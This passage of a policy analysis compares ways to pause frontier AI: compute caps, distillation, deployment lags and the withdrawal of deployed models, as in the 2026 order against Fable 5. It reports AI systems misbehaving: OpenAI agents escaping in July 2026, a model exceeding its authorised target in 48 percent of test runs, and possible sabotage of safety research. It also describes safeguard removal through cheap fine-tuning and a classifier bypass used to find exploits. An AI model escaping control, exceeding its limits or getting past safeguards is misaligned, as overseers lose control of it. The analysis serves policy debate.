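Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published results for five kinds of improvement: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, software that organises a model's work into steps, methods for choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning, where needed, usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

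Larch Mini, the hypothetical open-weight model, was trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If its users made improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, it would perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. With a twentyfold gain, it would match one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Larch 2 used. Users could make these improvements without a training run large enough for a regulator to notice.

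However, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each gain applies only to a particular set of tasks. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but not with French. The gains also overlap, so two methods that each give a fivefold gain may together give much less than a 25-fold gain if they correct the same mistakes.

Later studies made more direct measurements, though not always in the same unit. The evaluation group METR (2024) tested GPT-4 as an agent and found that OpenAI's post-training had improved it about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried to improve it further with better agent software, but the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. A skilled outside team may therefore find little to add once a developer has post-trained a model well.

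Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic (2025) asked language models to break into ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each. The models did badly when they had to write every command themselves. The researchers then built Incalmo, a program that turns a model's broad instructions, such as "scan this network", into the right commands. Small models using Incalmo fully succeeded on five of the ten networks, while larger models without it didn't fully succeed on any.

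In that experiment, the software mattered more than the size of the model. A compute cap doesn't limit such software, and anyone who writes a better version can improve every compatible model at once. A regulator that tested a model's hacking ability in July 2026 might have gotten a very different result in September, when it could have connected the model to Artex.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, by removing its safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A developer can screen fine-tuning requests for a closed model, but not for a model with open weights.

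A model's training still limits what software can get out of it. OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss-120b for harm before releasing it, but the model didn't reach the company's "High" level, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off even when a model can write much longer answers. Existing models will keep improving during a pause, sometimes suddenly, but probably less than they would if developers could also train larger ones. A training cap doesn't cover these gains, as critics say, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger view that training no longer matters.

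### Training on another model's answers

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher" model. A company that owns both can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outsider with API access usually sees only the finished text, so they send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers and train the student on the rest.

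Training a small model to imitate another model's answers costs little. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, a small open model they had trained on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $600. Its answers looked much like those of a commercial chatbot. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested models of this kind and found that they had mostly learned the style of the model they imitated. Human judges liked their answers, but the training hardly improved their performance on tasks that the examples covered poorly.

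Reasoning models made distillation more useful, because a smaller model can learn from the worked solution as well as the answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

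DeepSeek owned both models in that experiment. The best public evidence on distilling other companies' models comes from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, including about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

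Anthropic competes with all three companies and has an interest in making their success look copied. The number of exchanges shows that copying took place on a large scale, but not how much the student models gained or how far behind the three companies would be without it. DeepSeek's share was less than 1 percent of the total, which would be a small part of the data behind a major model, although a few well-chosen examples can help a great deal.

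A limit on training compute would do very little to prevent this. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. Training on all of them would take 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10), or about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, for a model that uses 13 billion parameters per token. That is a fortieth of MIRI's limit on post-training and a quarter of the amount at which its draft treaty requires approval. The 16 H100 chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored could finish the training in about two days.

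Some pauses could encourage the practice. If companies had to use all their computing to serve outside customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, prices might fall, and anyone who wanted to buy answers for training could buy more of them. The project's forecasters noticed that the paused companies could do something similar, by having a customer generate training data with their models and send back the best results, or by stockpiling data before the pause began. The forecasters would make companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use, and would have auditors or whistleblowers check. Those promises would not bind a foreign company that used the API under a false name.

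### The lag of open-weight models

Distillation is one reason open-weight models stay fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, using its general capability index, it put the average lag at about three months. The September 2026 proposal on breakout time gives a figure of six to eight months.

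These estimates use different methods, so they don't show that the lag shrank and then grew again. Public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is, since developers can train with the tests in mind. The most recent estimate, six to eight months, is one author's judgment.

If the leading companies stopped training in December 2026 while open-weight developers continued at their current pace, then by the summer of 2027 anyone could download a model as capable as the best one on sale when the halt began. Attackers who now have to get past a company's filters could then run an equally capable model without filters. In Gan's terms, the state hazard would rise during the pause even though the frontier had not advanced.

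A cap that also applied to open developers would slow this down, and a lower cap would slow it more. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would barely affect the developers of models such as V4-Flash, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would force them to make their models smaller or train them on less data. Better methods would gradually let them catch up. A rule that covers only the largest companies loses much of its protection against misuse within a year.

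### The case for halting the frontier anyway

Many supporters of a pause reply that they want it to prevent future systems from escaping human control, not to remedy present harm. A statement that AI company employees published in July called for the tools to pace development and singled out systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control (Fortune, 2026). A halt to frontier training would reduce that danger even if it prevented no data theft. The objection therefore shows that a training cap is incomplete, but it is no reason to reject one.

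This reply depends on a clear division between present and future dangers, which has become less clear. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were running on models that already existed. A rule that only prevented further training would have left them running. People who fear loss of control therefore have their own reason to want limits on existing models.

Supporters also argue that other laws can deal with present harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for medical tools, search engines and personal assistants. This approach works well when a known company sells a faulty product, such as one that gives bad financial advice or has undisclosed training data, but much less well against anonymous criminals who use a free model and a copied program. Hacking was already illegal, and removing Artex from GitHub didn't stop its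 spread.

For computer crime, better defence is the more promising alternative, and a halt could give defenders time to build it. AI also helps defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, described major technology companies fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month.

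For now, however, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the agency published in December, attributes the changed risk for all organisations to the continuing progress of frontier models. If each new model lets attackers find weaknesses faster than companies can fix them, a halt would help companies catch up. It would also deny defenders the next model, which might have helped them find and repair weaknesses first. On Chismon's view of the present balance, a halt would still help defenders more than it hurt them.

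The same halt would limit what rivals can learn through distillation. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the models they could distill would be less capable and the algorithms they could steal less advanced. This is a good answer to the claim that an open API defeats a pause, since a student that only copies its teacher will not usually surpass it. Rivals could still catch up to the frontier, however, and then continue with their own research unless the rule covers them as well.

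The time defenders would gain depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the strongest commercial ones. If only the leading companies halted, defenders would have perhaps six to eight months before attackers could download models as capable as the strongest on sale at the time of the halt. In that time, hospitals, town councils and small firms would have to replace old software, remove forgotten access keys and fix other weaknesses that many of them have tolerated for years.

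## Lines drawn by model generation or age

A pause can also forbid anything beyond a particular model or date. People know which model GPT-4 is and can look up when it came out, so this kind of limit is easy to explain to the public, but it is less precise than it sounds.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the labs to spend that time writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They encouraged work to make existing systems safer and more accurate, and did not ask for a pause on AI development in general.

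OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. It could have fully complied with the letter while still selling the model, connecting it to other software and signing up new customers. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He added that it was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety problems not covered by the letter.

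The letter did not say how to measure power. If it meant training compute, nobody outside OpenAI could apply the limit, because the company had declined to publish the figure for GPT-4. If it meant ability, the limit needed a test, and the letter named none. Tests can also disagree about which model is more capable. Google reported that Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but it scored well below GPT-4 on one test of common-sense reasoning. Google could not have known those scores when it started the training run. To enforce the letter, a regulator would have had to replace "GPT-4" with a compute or capability threshold, and would then have faced the problems of whichever it chose.

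The model that a pause names as its limit also determines which models safety researchers can study during the pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause meant for research, but it is weaker against the letter. Its signatories mainly wanted time to write rules and set up regulators, and those tasks do not require a stronger model.

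### Two ways to freeze the frontier

A freeze can hold each company at its current level, or it can set one ceiling at the leader's level and let the others catch up. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have set a single ceiling, since any company could have kept training until it matched GPT-4.

Suppose three invented companies, Larch, Alder and Birch, have best models that score 100, 90 and 80 on a general index, and each company gains two points a month when it is free to train. The table shows the scores after six months.

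| Company | At the start | No freeze | Each held at its own level | One ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 100 | 112 | 100 | 100 |
| Alder | 90 | 102 | 90 | 100, after five months |
| Birch | 80 | 92 | 80 | 92 |

Larch does best if each company stays at its own level. It keeps its whole lead without paying for another training run, and Alder and Birch can compete only on price. A new company without a model could not enter the market. If the three companies agreed to this among themselves, it would look much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

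Under the single ceiling, Alder catches up with Larch, and Birch closes more than half of its gap. Customers gain because they can choose between two equally good models. Larch loses its lead, so it has strong reason to oppose the rule. The danger also grows during the pause, because a thief could steal the strongest kind of model from two companies instead of one. A follower close to the ceiling may also overshoot it. For example, Alder could start a run at 98 and finish with a model that scores 104.

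A pause that holds each company at its own level also has to specify whether unreleased models count. If Larch's level includes the half-trained copy of Larch 3 that its staff already use, its ceiling depends on a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

If only one country freezes development, others can catch up with it, as they could under a single ceiling for everyone, but nothing stops them from passing it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it would have less to copy. The forecasters regard that year as a respite, after which the United States could speed up again. They based the figure on judgment, and it would be too high if Chinese developers depend less on American models than the forecasters assume.

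### When a model counts as new

A freeze on new generations works only if people can agree on what a generation is. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* presents the company's main model of autumn 2026 as "a new generation of intelligence", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated 3 September. Seventy-five days later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also sells a cheaper line called Sol, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists versions 6, 6.1 and 6.2 of it. By mid-November, at least five OpenAI models therefore had version numbers starting with 6.

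If a government had frozen model generations at GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been allowed based on its name alone, even though a ban on anything more capable than GPT-6 Astra would have made it illegal. Version numbers don't show whether two models came from the same initial training run, and a company could avoid a freeze by calling its next model 6.3.

European law has a definition of a new model that does not depend on names. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larch 2, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^25 FLOP. The original developer faces no such limit, because anything it does to a model after the first large training run begins counts as further development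 of the same model.

The Commission wrote this rule to settle who must do the testing and reporting. It is sensible for that purpose, since the original developer already has those duties. It would be far too loose as the definition of a new model in a pause, because fine-tuning can improve a model a great deal while using well under a third of the original training compute. Larch could post-train Larch 2 for years without producing a "new" model.

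Two proposals from late 2026 use stricter definitions. Both would make a company wait before using a new model in its own work. One is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), a bill introduced in the California legislature in early December. Its waiting period runs from the last change to a model's weights (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). During that period, the company may train the model further, test it, sell it, or run it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier AI research.

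The other proposal comes from annawang's (2026) forum post, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wanted to use. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period had passed. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each version were instead compared only with the one before it, a company could make a large gain in many small steps and never trigger the rule.

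Suppose Larch makes two changes to Larch 2, which has already completed its wait. One is a small safety fix. The other uses 10^24 FLOP, about 3 percent of the original training compute, to make the model much better at programming.

| What makes a model new | Safety fix | Programming upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's version number | New only if Larch says so | New only if Larch says so |
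| The Commission's guidelines | Same model | Same model |
| SB 27: any change to the weights | New wait | New wait |
| annawang: a substantial gain in capability | No wait | New wait |

SB 27's definition is the easiest to check, because a hash changes whenever the weights do. But it treats a repair like an upgrade, so it could discourage repairs to the models that a company uses for research. It's also unclear how a 14-day wait would apply to a company that updates its model every ten days. The wait would never end if all the updates counted as one model, but if each saved version counted separately, researchers could always use one that is at least two weeks old. Lifland and colleagues think the bill's definition is good but somewhat vague.

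annawang's rule spares the repair, but somebody has to judge what "substantially more capable" means. A developer that wrongly told the auditor that a family was exempt would pay a penalty. The post also provides for emergencies, in which the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

### Making companies wait

With an age rule, nobody has to decide where the frontier should stop. The AI Futures Project's version, from August 2026, would make companies wait nine months before using a model for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a lag and distinguishes it from a freeze, which sets a fixed level of capability above which companies may not use any model for AI research. Under a lag, the permitted level rises as models age. The AI Futures Project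 thinks one country could maintain a freeze by itself only if the level were fairly high.

If the lag had started on the date of its system card, GPT-6 Astra would become available for OpenAI's own AI research in June 2027, although customers have been using it since September 2026. Such a lag would reverse the usual order, in which staff work with a model for weeks or months before the public sees it. The forecasters like the reversal because it gives society time to react to a model before the model helps build its successor. A lag would also delay the point when a model could sabotage safety research or train the next model to share its aims.

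The reversal has drawbacks. OpenAI found the faults in its model for long tasks because a few staff were using it before release. If companies are barred from using a new model for research, and research is much of what they use models for, customers will be the first to encounter some of its faults. A company that can earn money from a model but can't do research with it also has a reason to release it sooner. elifland and romeo consider a uniform lag, which applies to customers as well. That would remove both the incentive to release sooner and the public's head start.

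How much a lag slows progress depends on how much AI contributes to research. In a deliberately simple model, research speeds up in proportion to the capability, A, of the best model that researchers may use. Without a lag, capability grows as

dA/dt = k × A(t)

and doubles at regular intervals. With a lag of L months, researchers work with the model of L months ago:

dA/dt = k × A(t − L)

Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate r, which satisfies

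r = k × e^(−rL)

The table gives the resulting doubling times, in months, for worlds where capability would otherwise double every year or every two months.

| Lag | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| 14 days | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| 9 months | 17.2 | 5.8 |

A nine-month lag makes the doubling time 44 percent longer in the slow world and almost three times as long in the fast one, though a lag doesn't stop growth in either. The AI Futures Project notes that a lag also slows fast growth more in its own, much more detailed model, and it sees a political advantage in this. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept the rule, because they will lose little by it if they are right.

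Enforcement is harder than checking a date because an auditor has to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Writing a training program clearly does, but fixing a general tool that the training team also uses may not. The forecasters think auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. Ideally, the forecasters would exempt safety research and testing, but they would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

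Developers might get around the rule through other companies. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 would let a start-up do AI research with a large developer's newest model straight away, and the results might reach the developer. The bill also exempts models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. A new model within that limit may already be better than the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would permit, in which case researchers would use the smaller one. The group supports the bill, and advised one of its co-sponsors on it, but wants that exemption removed or revised.

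### Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei (2026), the head of a leading developer, took up the idea that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejects a halt and proposes a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He describes recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end is the use of AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which companies have done for years. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt.

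Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for research into more capable models. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment.

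Anthropic also delayed the first and largest training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He would extend the delay if necessary.

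Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, and no progress happens during the waits, he writes, Anthropic's promise would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

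His 84 days may even be too high. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is small because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his first essay, Amodei had written of gaining "an extra year or two".

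Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the same model. A 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than anything Anthropic has promised. Since both studies rely on the same model with very uncertain inputs, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

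Lifland rates the 14 days more highly than Häggström does, calling the effect "non-negligible" and the practice useful. The training delay does worse in the model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is a little too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so better methods would keep accumulating during the delay. Better protection of the weights could still justify the delay, but a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure that benefit.

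Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was a sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of large training runs and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Roger Dearnaley defended the refusal to stop unilaterally. He argued that stopping is a bad bet for a company that believes things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. The percentages are his illustration, and the argument works only if the company is in fact the safer builder, which every competitor is inclined to believe about itself.

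Much of the dispute is about what the time is for. A short wait is quite useful if 14 days is enough to find the serious faults in a new model. annawang would start at 10 days and might go up to 90, because some problems appear only when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, which no waiting period on this scale could provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, a view that makes a short wait seem reasonable.

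### Old models and safe models

An age rule keeps up with the frontier without revision, unlike a compute cap or a capability test. A company can prove a model's age by filing a hash of its weights, which doesn't disclose them.

However, the waiting period ends whether or not anyone has made the model safe. If the models behind the July 2026 escape had finished training by then, a nine-month rule would allow OpenAI to use them for AI research from April 2027, with no further test. annawang mentions that the wait could instead end only when the developer meets some condition. This would turn the age rule back into a capability threshold or a safety test, and the auditor could no longer check compliance from dates alone.

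Older models can also be more dangerous than newer ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how its models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products, and one evaluation is weak evidence of how either model behaves elsewhere. But a freeze on new generations in August 2026 would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol and without GPT-6 Astra, and a nine-month rule would keep OpenAI's researchers on the older model well after the better-behaved one had gone on sale.

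## Restricting or withdrawing models in use

A pause could also cover models that people already use, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its effect would depend on who holds the weights.

### Who can switch a model off

A company that sells a model through an API can withdraw it on its own within hours. Anthropic received the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. At 10:29 that evening, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) carried the Associated Press report that both were offline. The process can be slower when cloud companies also offer the model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft did with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's own services reopened on 1 July, but promises access through the cloud companies only "as quickly as possible".

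When a developer withdraws a model, any customer's program that calls it by name stops working. Changing the name in the program takes a minute, but the substitute model may behave differently, so a careful company has to repeat its tests. Developers therefore usually announce a retirement well in advance. Some people also grow attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained.

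Withdrawing a model does not remove the malware it has already written or the models that rival companies have trained on its answers. The developer also keeps the weights, so it can still use the model internally, and a thief can still steal it.

A developer that supplies only selected customers knows who they are and can readmit them one group at a time. Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use it again, five days before the public got Fable 5 back. The people who use Mythos 5 to find software flaws before criminals do had lost access to it for two weeks.

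Some customers want a copy of a model on their own machines because they can't send confidential data elsewhere. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models on hardware that sits in the customer's building and can run without an internet connection. A developer can't switch off a disconnected machine remotely, but it can hold the customer to a contract or install software that needs a new digital key every month. With a monthly key, a withdrawal would take up to a month, unless the customer found a way to run the model without one. A shorter interval would speed up withdrawal but increase the chance that a hospital lost its system because somebody forgot to renew the key.

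Developers cannot recall open weights once other people have downloaded them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded it put copies back online.

Governments could still act against the companies that run open models for others. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the kind of model that the Artex attackers preferred, has 284 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 142 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory of an H100 chip. Most users of such a model therefore rent hardware or buy access from a hosting company. Ordering those companies to stop would quickly cut off ordinary businesses, but an attacker with a few chips, a stolen cloud account or a foreign host could carry on.

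### Steps short of withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts the emergency plans of computer security teams to AI. Under this plan, a developer that discovers a danger after release can block some users or admit only those it has vetted, limit how often people may call the model, remove a function such as web access, forbid a particular use or, as a last resort, shut the model down. The paper advises developers to make customers accept such interruptions in advance. The plan excludes open-weight models because the developer could not enforce most of these restrictions.

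Companies now use many of these measures. Anthropic restricts the use of Fable 5 for hacking through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a user who finds a small gap in the filter will usually only get an answer to one of those. A more serious bypass would give the user access to one dangerous ability, and a "universal" bypass would give access to a whole class of them.

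After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks routine programming and debugging requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating a bypass. The score would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If companies and governments agreed on such a scale, they could decide in advance which scores should lead to a better filter and which to withdrawal. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, such as a bypass that someone is using to cripple a power grid, but it doesn't commit to taking the model down.

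Identity checks are another option. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its most capable models through the API. Better checks would also let a government issue narrower orders. Anthropic had to shut out everybody in June because it couldn't reliably verify customers' nationality as they used the models. But identity checks do little to stop attackers who use stolen keys or illegal resellers, as many did that autumn, because the account belongs to somebody else.

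A government could use these steps to impose a pause. For example, it might keep every chatbot available but forbid companies from letting models run commands on other people's computers without a person's approval.

### The European power of withdrawal

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. The article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is more drastic.

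The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning complete products built around a model. A withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also aims to return or disable the copies existing customers have. The difference is small for a model offered through an API, but an open-weight model can only be withdrawn.

A company that refuses a request from the European Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. It may also hold a formal dialogue with a company before making a request. If the company offers to reduce a risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

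This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, changed several of the Act's other dates shortly before, but not this one (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). The amended text also keeps the later compliance deadline of 2 August 2027 for general-purpose models that companies put on the market before 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*).

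The European Commission describes the Act as applying to those older models only from August 2027. If so, the Commission would probably have to wait until then to withdraw GPT-4 or any other model of that age. The delay gives companies time to prepare documents and tests, but it is a serious gap if the aim is to limit models already in use. The delay might also cover improved versions, because the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later training of its own model as work on the same model. If Larch had put Larch 2 on sale in the spring of 2025, it could argue that a 2026 upgrade also had until August 2027 to comply.

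The Commission also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. They could investigate one or two suspect models thoroughly, but a pause that covered every large model in use would need far more staff or a much simpler test.

### The American order against Fable 5

The United States has no general law for taking an AI model off the market, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to do so. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence for something that didn't previously require one. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the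 department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June letting the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but ABC News reported that companies could choose whether to take part.

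According to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the security concern. The company later linked the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

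Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a broader reason for the order. According to S&P Global, he said it followed from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The two accounts are compatible, because Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 behind a filter, and a bypass that produces nothing new may still show that the filter on a dangerous model can fail. Anthropic's tests show that this bypass did little harm, but they don't show how likely a worse one was.

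The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost 19 days offline. All of Anthropic's other models had stayed available. Anthropic had objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. But it supports a government power to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

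The legal basis is also uncertain. The letter relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the Cyber Security News article *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Export rules normally apply when someone releases technology to a foreigner, but API customers receive a model's answers, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter named the models, not their answers, and that the department has said potential access does not count as a release. Anthropic complied, and the order ended without settling the question.

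Export law would be a poor basis for a general pause. A company able to check nationality could keep serving Americans, and its American staff could keep using the model internally. The rules largely exempt published technology, which would include most open weights. The Federal Trade Commission can also make a company delete a model if the company has broken consumer law. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models developed with customers' pictures. The commission would have to show that a company had deceived or mistreated consumers, so it could not order deletion just because a model was dangerous.

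### Rules for running a model

A regulator could also leave a model on the market and limit how companies run it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the compute thresholds in the AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code counts the compute used to run a model. This gap affects only what triggers the duties. Once a model has crossed the European threshold in training, its developer must keep reducing risks and reporting serious incidents while people use it.

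Ansari lists twenty ways to govern inference and sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. A provider might record how much computing each customer uses, prove that it is running the model it has declared, or cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty methods as relying on technology that is already commercial. The rating shows only that a major provider uses the technology, not that a regulator could trust the results. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

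Methods for restricting or withdrawing a model in use work best when the company running it cooperates and the users have limited skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, though the controls on the platform around it may remain in place.

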